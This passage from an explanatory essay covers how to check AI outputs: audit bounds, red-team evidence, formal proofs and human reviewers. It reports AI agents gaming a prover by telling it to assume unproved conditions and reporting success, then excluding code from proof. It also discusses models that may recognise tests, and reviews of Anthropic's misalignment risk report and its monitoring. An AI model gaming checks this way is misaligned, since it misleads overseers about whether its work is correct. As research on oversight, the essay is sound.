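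The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three executions in a trillion. Engineers can measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time, then use multiplication to get a joint rate that is too low to measure directly.

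Butler and Finelli reject this because the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that. Hardware parts wear out separately, but programming faults come from human reasoning, and different teams can go wrong in the same place. In their example, with one execution a second, assuming independence gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million for an hour of operation. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

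Testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently either. The whole system can meet its target only if two versions fail together less often than the target allows, so measuring their joint failure rate takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be hundreds of times more frequent than independence predicts, yet engineers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see none and might conclude that the versions were independent.

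The best-known experiment on this question, by Knight and Leveson, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some researchers disputed such experiments. Butler and Finelli note that the programs failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, so the result does not carry over directly to highly reliable software. Experiments of this kind can refute independence but cannot confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need. An agency that multiplies the miss rates of two AI checks also assumes independence, and the correlated errors described above are direct evidence against that assumption.

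More recent methods need fewer runs because they use knowledge of where failures can occur. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they arise, Ray and Thakkar's method needs only three million clean runs on the remainder instead of three billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes that language models' failures cluster, and concentrates sampling on the kinds of problem where failures are common. Its test cases were variations on school mathematics problems, where a program can generate new questions and supply the correct answers, neither of which it can do for benefit appeals.

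### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the cases the system will face. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) met this assumption by testing control programs in a simulator that was reset to a new random starting state before every run. The agency comes close when it samples at random from its own decisions, but only for the month it sampled. If a factory closes and thousands of people file an unusual kind of claim, last month's audit does not cover those claims. Old appeals, like the ones Nevada used before launch, are even weaker evidence because the law and the claimants may have changed.

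The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every wrong decision they review. If they notice only half, a clean audit of 300 supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%, and a batch with 50 wrong decisions passes about 45% of the time. A larger sample can make up for that, but not for an error that auditors never notice, such as the repealed rule in the agency's own table.

A clean record, like a false acceptance rate, applies to only one version of the system, so a new drafting model needs a new record. Correcting a fault also creates a new version. If engineers find a fault on run 250, fix it and continue to run 300, they have tested the corrected program only 50 times. The earlier runs still provide some evidence because most of the program is unchanged, but relying on them requires an argument that the fix broke nothing else.

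Finally, the auditors must choose the sample size beforehand. Ray and Thakkar warn that an ordinary confidence bound no longer holds if people look at the results to decide when to stop, so they use a wider bound that remains valid whenever testing stops. Quietly repeating the audit is worse, since an agency with 50 wrong decisions in its batch that drew a new sample after every failed audit would have about a two-in-three chance of drawing a clean sample within five attempts.

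### Guarantees about the average

Conformal methods use cases with known answers to give a guarantee about new ones, without assuming anything about how the AI model works. Suppose the agency has 999 past appeals whose correct outcomes it knows, and the model scores each possible outcome by how badly it fits the file. The agency records the correct outcome's score in each appeal and takes the 950th smallest of the 999 scores as a cut-off. For a new appeal, the tool keeps every outcome that scores at or below the cut-off.

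If the new appeal comes from the same mix of cases, the score of its correct outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. That score falls within the first 950 places at least 95% of the time, so the tool keeps the correct outcome at least that often.

The tool may keep both "pay" and "refuse", which is always correct but doesn't help decide the appeal. If it does so in half of all appeals, every error falls in the other half, where the tool keeps at most one outcome. The error rate there can reach 10%, although the overall guarantee is 95%. An agency that wants to automate the appeals with a single remaining outcome therefore needs a bound on the error rate for those appeals.

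*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for AI judges. Using a set of cases with known answers, the method selects the judgements that meet a threshold, counts the errors among them, and derives an upper bound on the error rate of the selected judgements. It uses the same binomial reasoning as the rule of three, extended to samples that contain some errors.

Even this is only a bound on an average. Suppose nine in ten claimants have ordinary jobs and the rest are seasonal workers, and the tool is right for 99% of the first group but only 59% of the second. The average is 95%, so the agency can keep its promise even though the tool is wrong for about two in five seasonal workers. The agency can calibrate the tool separately for seasonal workers if it has enough of their past cases, but accuracy will still vary within any group.

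Suppose the repealed rule behind the refusal of the laid-off cook's claim affects one claimant in 200. If the tool always applies that rule, all of those claimants get a wrong decision, but the average error rate from this cause is only 0.5%. Nobody can identify those claimants from the average alone.

### Clean records for frontier models

AI companies test their most advanced models for dangerous behaviour before release, but the failures that matter most are rare or have never happened. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean result shows on a test the size of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. By the rule of three, it supports an upper bound of just under 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would pass only about once in 190 tests, so a clean result is strong evidence against a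 rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish between them.

Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, but also finds that larger benchmarks cannot solve the problem of very rare harm. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not double the odds that a model has half the given rate rather than the full rate. More skilful testing would help more. If a team of attackers would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones, a single failed attack is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those success rates are invented, and a real team would have to show that its attacks distinguish unsafe models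 from safe ones that well.

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can detect a test and always behaves in one particular way when it detects one, more prompts mostly show the same behaviour again. Kaur notes that all the prompts together then cannot provide more evidence about the model than that one way of behaving does.

Tests of AI agents have a further complication, because an agent in use can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use while this record still shows, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back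 to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in use than in the tests, which the tests cannot show.

For the gravest risks, companies therefore rely on arguments combining many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers risks including catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog post on the report's security implications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The limitations Anthropic lists resemble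 the weak points of the agency's audit. The models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, they may have undiscovered capabilities, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker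 than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is the most serious of these reasons. The agency can calculate that a batch with 50 wrong decisions would pass its audit one time in five, but nobody can calculate how often a dangerously misaligned model would pass Anthropic's assessment, so whoever signs for a model's release has to rely on judgement. The reassurance from limited capabilities also weakens as models become more capable.

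Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more non-public data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

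In an earlier review, published in February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent, obvious failures. They are much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that occurs only in unusual circumstances, and they count for little if nobody would have noticed the misbehaviour. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI filters that screen for misuse. During those months, the lack of alerts from the affected filters was no evidence against misuse.

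## What a machine-checked proof certifies

The benefits agency can use an audit sample to estimate how often its decisions are wrong, but most cases remain unexamined. A mathematical proof can cover every case, and a computer can check the proof step by step. Formal verification means proving in this way that a program, or anything else with an exact description, satisfies a written specification.

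### How a proof covers every case

Suppose a caseworker decides whether a claimant qualifies, and a program calculates the weekly payment. The program pays half the claimant's average weekly wage, or $500 if half the wage is more than that. The agency wants to be sure it never pays more than $500. If staff try 300 wages and see no overpayment, the rule of three supports an upper bound of about 1% on the overpayment rate, and only for wages drawn in the same way. A proof needs two cases. Either half the wage is at most $500 and the program pays that amount, or half the wage is more than $500 and the program pays exactly $500. Every possible wage falls into one of these cases, including wages no claimant has ever earned.

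Proving a statement about data of any length usually requires induction. Suppose the claim is that total payments never exceed $500 times the number of weeks. For zero weeks, the payments and the limit are both zero. If the claim holds for some number of weeks, one more week adds at most $500 to the payments and exactly $500 to the limit, so the claim still holds. It therefore holds for any number of weeks.

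Before a computer can check such an argument, somebody has to write both the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel is a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results or axioms (statements assumed without proof). It rejects the whole proof if any step is unjustified, no matter who wrote the proof or how. A kernel without faults has a false acceptance rate of zero for the statement it checks, so an AI system can keep trying until a proof passes. But the same practice let wrong drafts of benefit rulings through.

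A machine-checked proof can certify a statement about a whole program. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Even a 100-byte file has about 10²⁴¹ possible contents, too many for anyone to test. Daneshvar, Karimi and colleagues argue for this reason in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that passing a finite set of tests cannot provide a general guarantee, however much work goes into the tests.

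### What the statement leaves out

The proof about the $500 limit would also succeed for a program that paid everybody nothing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a real example. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated method exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered ones.

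The original request is often ambiguous. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. A proof can show that the program does either of these things, but not which one the person meant. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

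Lean's reference manual likewise treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions. Even after the strictest check the manual describes, a reader still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel and the surrounding tools implement it correctly, and that nobody made a mistake in the statement. Anyone who runs a verified program also relies on the hardware and on the compiler that translates the program into machine code.

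### Security software that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the largest worked example, in which AI agents at a German security company wrote encryption and secure-communication software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove reads the code and its specification and derives proof obligations, statements that must all be true for the code to meet the specification. It then uses automatic solvers to prove each one. In this project it proved 49,280 obligations. About a tenth of them concern a component that a person wrote, and the rest concern code the agents wrote.

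The number of obligations is a poor guide to what the proofs established. For some components, including the AES cipher and the common hash functions, GNATprove proved that the code computes the intended function. For every communication protocol and every scheme designed to resist quantum computers, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside the allotted memory, so the code could still compute the wrong result.

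FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, encodes a message by packing its bits into a list of numbers. How many bits go into each number depends on the parameter set, which fixes the scheme's size and strength. The agent's encoder always packed two, which is correct for the smallest set and wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the encoder passed the published tests for the smallest set. Known-answer tests for the larger sets, which compare the program's output with official results, exposed the error. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. It may be more accurate to call the specification incomplete, because GNATprove had checked FrodoKEM only for run-time errors and no obligation covered the number of bits.

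The other error was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of those values. GNATprove again discharged every obligation. The opening exchange between the computers also worked, because it does not use these keys. Interoperability testing revealed the error when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet did not decrypt correctly. If the program had connected only to a copy of itself, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

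The agents also worked around the prover. When one agent could not prove some required conditions, it inserted commands that told GNATprove to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned it, but an agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Banning all exclusions is impractical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person therefore still has to read the list of what a proof assumes and what it skips.

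FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who wrote and proved a similar version by hand. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in time, but warns that a single comparison is only illustrative. If the saving is anywhere near that large, checking the specification will become the most time-consuming part of the job.

### How often formal statements are wrong

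Researchers test AI provers on collections of formal statements, each translated from a theorem, exercise or programming task in ordinary language. A translation is unfaithful if it does not express the same claim as the original. ProofNet, a collection of university-level mathematics, has had at least two audits, in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) and *Ground False* (An and colleagues, 2026). In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of programming tasks with formal specifications. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) audited their own collection, AnnalsChallenge, before releasing it.

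| Collection | Audit | Statements with errors |
|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* | 118 of 371 (32%) |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | 204 of 367 (56%) |
| CLEVER | Sosso and colleagues | 80 of 161 (50%) |
| AnnalsChallenge | Browning and colleagues | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The AnnalsChallenge result is the most informative because its statements were the most carefully prepared. Mathematicians experienced in Lean wrote them by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth, yet AI models still found mistakes in 11. For another seven, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Browning and colleagues fixed all of these before release, and nobody had found another mistake by early October. The CLEVER figure is also fairly reliable, since the benchmark's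 creators accepted every finding.

The two ProofNet figures differ partly because people disagree about what counts as faithful, as An and colleagues acknowledge. When they applied their method to six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. They attribute most of this variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark.

Of the 204 unfaithful ProofNet statements, 104 are mathematically false. These are less dangerous than the other 100, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, and a failed attempt gives somebody a reason to look at the statement again. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that two AI provers solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved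 two.

The other 100 differ from the original without being false, so a prover may well prove them and nobody may notice the difference. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a ProofNet statement that originally covers spaces over both the real and the complex numbers. The Lean version covers only the complex ones, so a valid proof of it would leave the real case unproved.

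Some errors come from conventions in the formal language. Lean's counting numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 gives 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers for such errors over 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checkers flagged 4,833 possible problems, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Half of those 398 were unproved axioms in the files of a single benchmark. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many of the flags are false alarms.

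AI systems now write many formal statements, and better systems make fewer mistakes. If a problem has only one answer but Lean can prove two different answers from its formal version, that version must be unfaithful. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and flagged 1.8% of them. The true share of unfaithful statements is probably higher, since a statement can be unfaithful without allowing two answers.

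Results are worse when the translator can choose something easy to prove. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used Lean to check ordinary written solutions, and estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the problem. The estimate is rough because it rests on 45 examples that one person reviewed. For a problem whose answer was 129, one proved statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

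### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that was invalid but that Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day, which Lean (2026) describes in its release notes. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' account at length.

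Lean has several independently written kernels (Lean, 2026) so that one can catch another's mistakes. The main outside checker, nanoda, did not have the official kernel's bug, but an outdated version accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug. The nanoda developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so the latest version would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because the relevant part was ported from the official code.

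Two unrelated bugs would rarely let the same accidental mistake through, but this disproof had a form that got past both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A second checker therefore protects better against accidental errors than against something that searches for weaknesses in both. It still helped here, because the disproof needed two separate bugs to get through, and it helps most when users keep both checkers up to date.

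The bug was in the kernel's code, not in the theory behind Lean. Only specially constructed input could reach it, because Lean's normal interface catches the problem. The mathematical results that AI systems proved in 2026 remain valid. AI has also made the checkers stronger. OpenAI's models later found three more such faults, which also required deliberately constructed input. Lean (2026) reports in its September release notes that the developers fixed them and added further safeguards.

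### The code around the proof

A verified program runs alongside code that nobody has verified. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent tested lean-zip with 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. It also found that the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no theorem covered, had a fault that could crash the program. The bugs that earlier researchers found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were likewise in its unverified front end.

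Cryptographic software gives similar evidence. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code, in two libraries whose makers advertised formal verification. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A developer closely involved in one of the libraries replies in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade, bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components while large verified ones stayed free of them. The two agree on much of this, and Kobeissi's complaint is mainly about makers who do not tell users where the verified part ends.

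The compiler can also behave differently from the definitions used in a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text operation for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. The security firm used this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof used an option that trusts compiled code, and Lean lists that option among a theorem's assumptions, so this was not a kernel bug. Lean's developers fixed the last part of the problem within five days. Philipp's software depends on a compiler that nobody has verified, so a compiler bug could undo a guarantee that holds for the source code.

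### From reading the argument to judging the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof of it, completed in 2026, has 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read them to know that the theorem is true, but a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated above, that its definitions are the usual ones and that the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes the same division of labour for AI output in general, with a human checking the question and leaving the answer to the verifier.

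The human task becomes much smaller, but people are not necessarily good at it. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether, in a simple game, formal specifications would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, valid or not, and those who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident. Mathematicians checking a statement in their own field probably do better, but the 11 mistakes in AnnalsChallenge show that they miss errors too. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three translations of textbook statements that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

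People may do better if they judge examples instead of formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which different versions of an AI-written program produce different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark tasks. The benefits agency could try having a lawyer decide a few invented claims on which two formal versions of a rule give different results, which would not require the lawyer to read any Lean.

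### Which outputs can have a formal specification

Software is the most promising case, because a program already has an exact form and many of its requirements do too. Philipp proposes that standards bodies also publish their technical standards in machine-readable form, which would have caused proofs to fail for both the encoder error and the swapped SSH values. But even in software, some requirements are not exact. No proof obligation can express whether a screen layout looks acceptable, and 13 of the 161 short programming exercises in CLEVER had descriptions with more than one valid reading.

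Research mathematics is exact, but a theorem can be stated formally only if its terms have formal definitions, and many of these do not exist yet. Browning and colleagues considered 207 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* and formalised the main results of 50, starting with the easiest. In several fields, they found it essentially impossible to state the theorems in Lean at present.

Most outputs that need an approver can be formally specified only in part. Somebody could prove that dosing software never recommends more than a stated maximum for a patient's weight, but not that the drug is right for that patient or that a nurse entered the weight correctly. In a benefit ruling, the payment formula, filing deadline and minimum period of work can be formally specified, but judgements about witnesses and reasons for quitting cannot.

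Miranda is more optimistic and expects that most of what people care about, including love, can in principle be described mathematically. That may be true, but a description would not settle what the agency needs to know. A legislature that writes "good cause" into a statute usually wants officials to weigh circumstances it could not foresee. If programmers replaced the phrase with a list of accepted reasons, a prover could check every ruling against the list. But the agency would be applying a different rule from the one the legislature passed, and somebody would have to defend the list.

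## How many errors human approvers catch

The 9,360 decisions that pass the benefits agency's automated check go to an approver, and 50 of them are wrong. The approver, like the automated check, can miss errors. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that the approver notices and corrects. If d is 40%, the approver corrects 20 of the 50 and signs the other 30, which lowers the residual error rate from 0.53% to 0.32%.

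An approver can also change a correct decision to a wrong one. The batch contains 9,310 correct decisions, so an approver who wrongly changed one in 465 of them would add 20 errors and cancel the benefit of the review. As with a second automated check, the agency has to measure d on the errors that the first check let through, most of which look plausible.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Many of the experiments on people who receive wrong advice from AI come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly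 when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Other kinds of scan give similar results. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that when an AI system overlooked an abnormality on an image, readers followed it in 70% of cases, although the system greatly improved their readings overall. Detection also depends on the type of error, so a single figure for d leaves out a lot of variation. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist to read each mammogram corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

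People trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it did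 not measure how the physicians would have done alone or how much the training helped.

The most detailed figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

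In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source did.

These counts are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the physicians' views of the sources, so a physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Relying on the sources was also reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on only 66% of the others. But the sources were a poor guide when a wrong answer looked well supported, and such answers are also the most likely to pass an automated check.

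The physicians also had an advantage over most approvers because they worked out their own answers before seeing the AI's. A referee who reads a finished ruling first has no conclusion of their own to compare it with.

### Checking what an agent did

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser and other programs for its user. Reviewing its work is harder than reviewing a single answer, because a mistake at any of dozens of steps can make the result wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

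In the first study, participants used an agent called Magentic-UI on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

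The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because a plan can be sensible even when the agent carries out one of its steps badly.

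For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four results with each interface, two right and two wrong, and could use the web freely. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two right results that participants had rejected with the original interface.

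The new interface did make participants faster at finding errors, cutting the average time per error found from 271 seconds to 230. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong result, with an average rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the original interface. If an organisation asks approvers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about, such an upgrade might therefore lead them to escalate fewer of the wrong results.

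### Why people miss rare errors

Between 30% and 50% of the AI's outputs were wrong in the Dratsch experiment, the Pakistani trial and the last study of agents. At the agency, only one in 187 of the decisions an approver reviews is wrong. At five minutes a file, an approver sees a wrong decision about every two working days, and one who notices 40% of them corrects about one a week.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found this effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about reviewing AI output and adds that reviewers check less when errors are rare. Someone who has read a hundred files without finding an error has good reason to expect none in the next one and tends to stop looking sooner.

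Warning signs are also less informative when errors are rare. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of the agency's wrong decisions and in 5% of its right ones. An approver would see 40 odd-looking wrong decisions a month and about 466 odd-looking right ones, so only 8% of the suspicions would be justified. If one decision in 20 were wrong, 46% of the suspicions would be justified. Even a conscientious approver who follows up a dozen suspicions and finds no errors will probably stop following them up.

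The detection rates in the experiments may therefore be higher than at an agency whose AI rarely errs. They could also be lower, because study participants have no claimant to worry about and may be using the tool for the first time, and some worked under tight time limits.

Human approvers can catch even fewer errors when the AI model is better. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI, who stayed more critical and improved with practice.

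Such a reversal could happen at the benefits agency, but only with certain numbers. If a new model reduces the wrong decisions that reach the approver from 50 to 40, and d falls from 40% to 20%, then 32 errors remain instead of 30. If the new model reduces the wrong decisions to 25, fewer errors remain than before even if the approver stops reading altogether. Only a large enough improvement in the model is therefore certain to outweigh any loss of attention. In both cases the approver catches fewer errors, and a signature on a decision is weaker evidence that somebody examined it.

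### What it costs to keep reviewers attentive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying people to stay attentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their reasoning: a reviewer has to put effort into every output, but that effort makes a difference only for the few that are wrong.

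Suppose a careful review takes five minutes, which the approver values at $3.33. The agency cannot see whether the approver read the file, so it pays a bonus for every decision that turns out to be right. An approver who signs without reading earns the bonus in 186 cases out of 187. Careful reading changes the outcome only if the draft is wrong and the approver notices, which happens about once in 468 files. The bonus must therefore be at least 468 times $3.33, or about $1,560, to make reading worth the effort. The agency would have to pay over $14 million a month in bonuses for about $31,000 worth of work. The bonus would have to be ten times larger if errors became ten times rarer.

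Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If p is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking only a random sample and paying a fixed amount for each correct result in it does not avoid this. More complex schemes, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, may slow the growth, but the payment still increases without limit as p approaches zero.

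The argument assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that nobody fines them for mistakes. Many referees care whether a claimant gets the right decision, and some fear being blamed for signing a wrong one. Wharton says that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. That seems plausible, but the model can't prove it because it is one of the model's assumptions.

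Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the files and paying the approver a bonus for each one corrected. If the agency plants an error in 2% of the files, an approver who reads carefully would earn a bonus about once in 125 files, however good the AI is. A bonus of about $417 would then be enough, and the bonuses would total about $31,000 a month, which is the value of the approver's effort.

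With planted errors, approvers would also encounter errors more often, in about one file in 40 instead of one in 187. The agency could estimate d by counting how many planted errors the approvers catch. But the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or approvers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The agency could reuse mistakes that staff have corrected, but it has no record of those that everybody missed. It also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

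Reviewers may also respond very differently to these incentives. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, giving it to an AI system and checking the result, and giving it to the system without checking. In the model, small differences in how well workers detect errors can lead to completely different choices. A better AI system can lead some workers to stop checking, which may leave the employer worse off. They stop because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them, not because of automation bias. If the model is right, an agency should not expect attention to decline gradually or equally among its approvers, and an average detection rate could hide a few who have stopped reading.

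### More decisions than hours

Even a perfectly motivated approver needs time. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this as a condition for meaningful review:

V × L ≤ C

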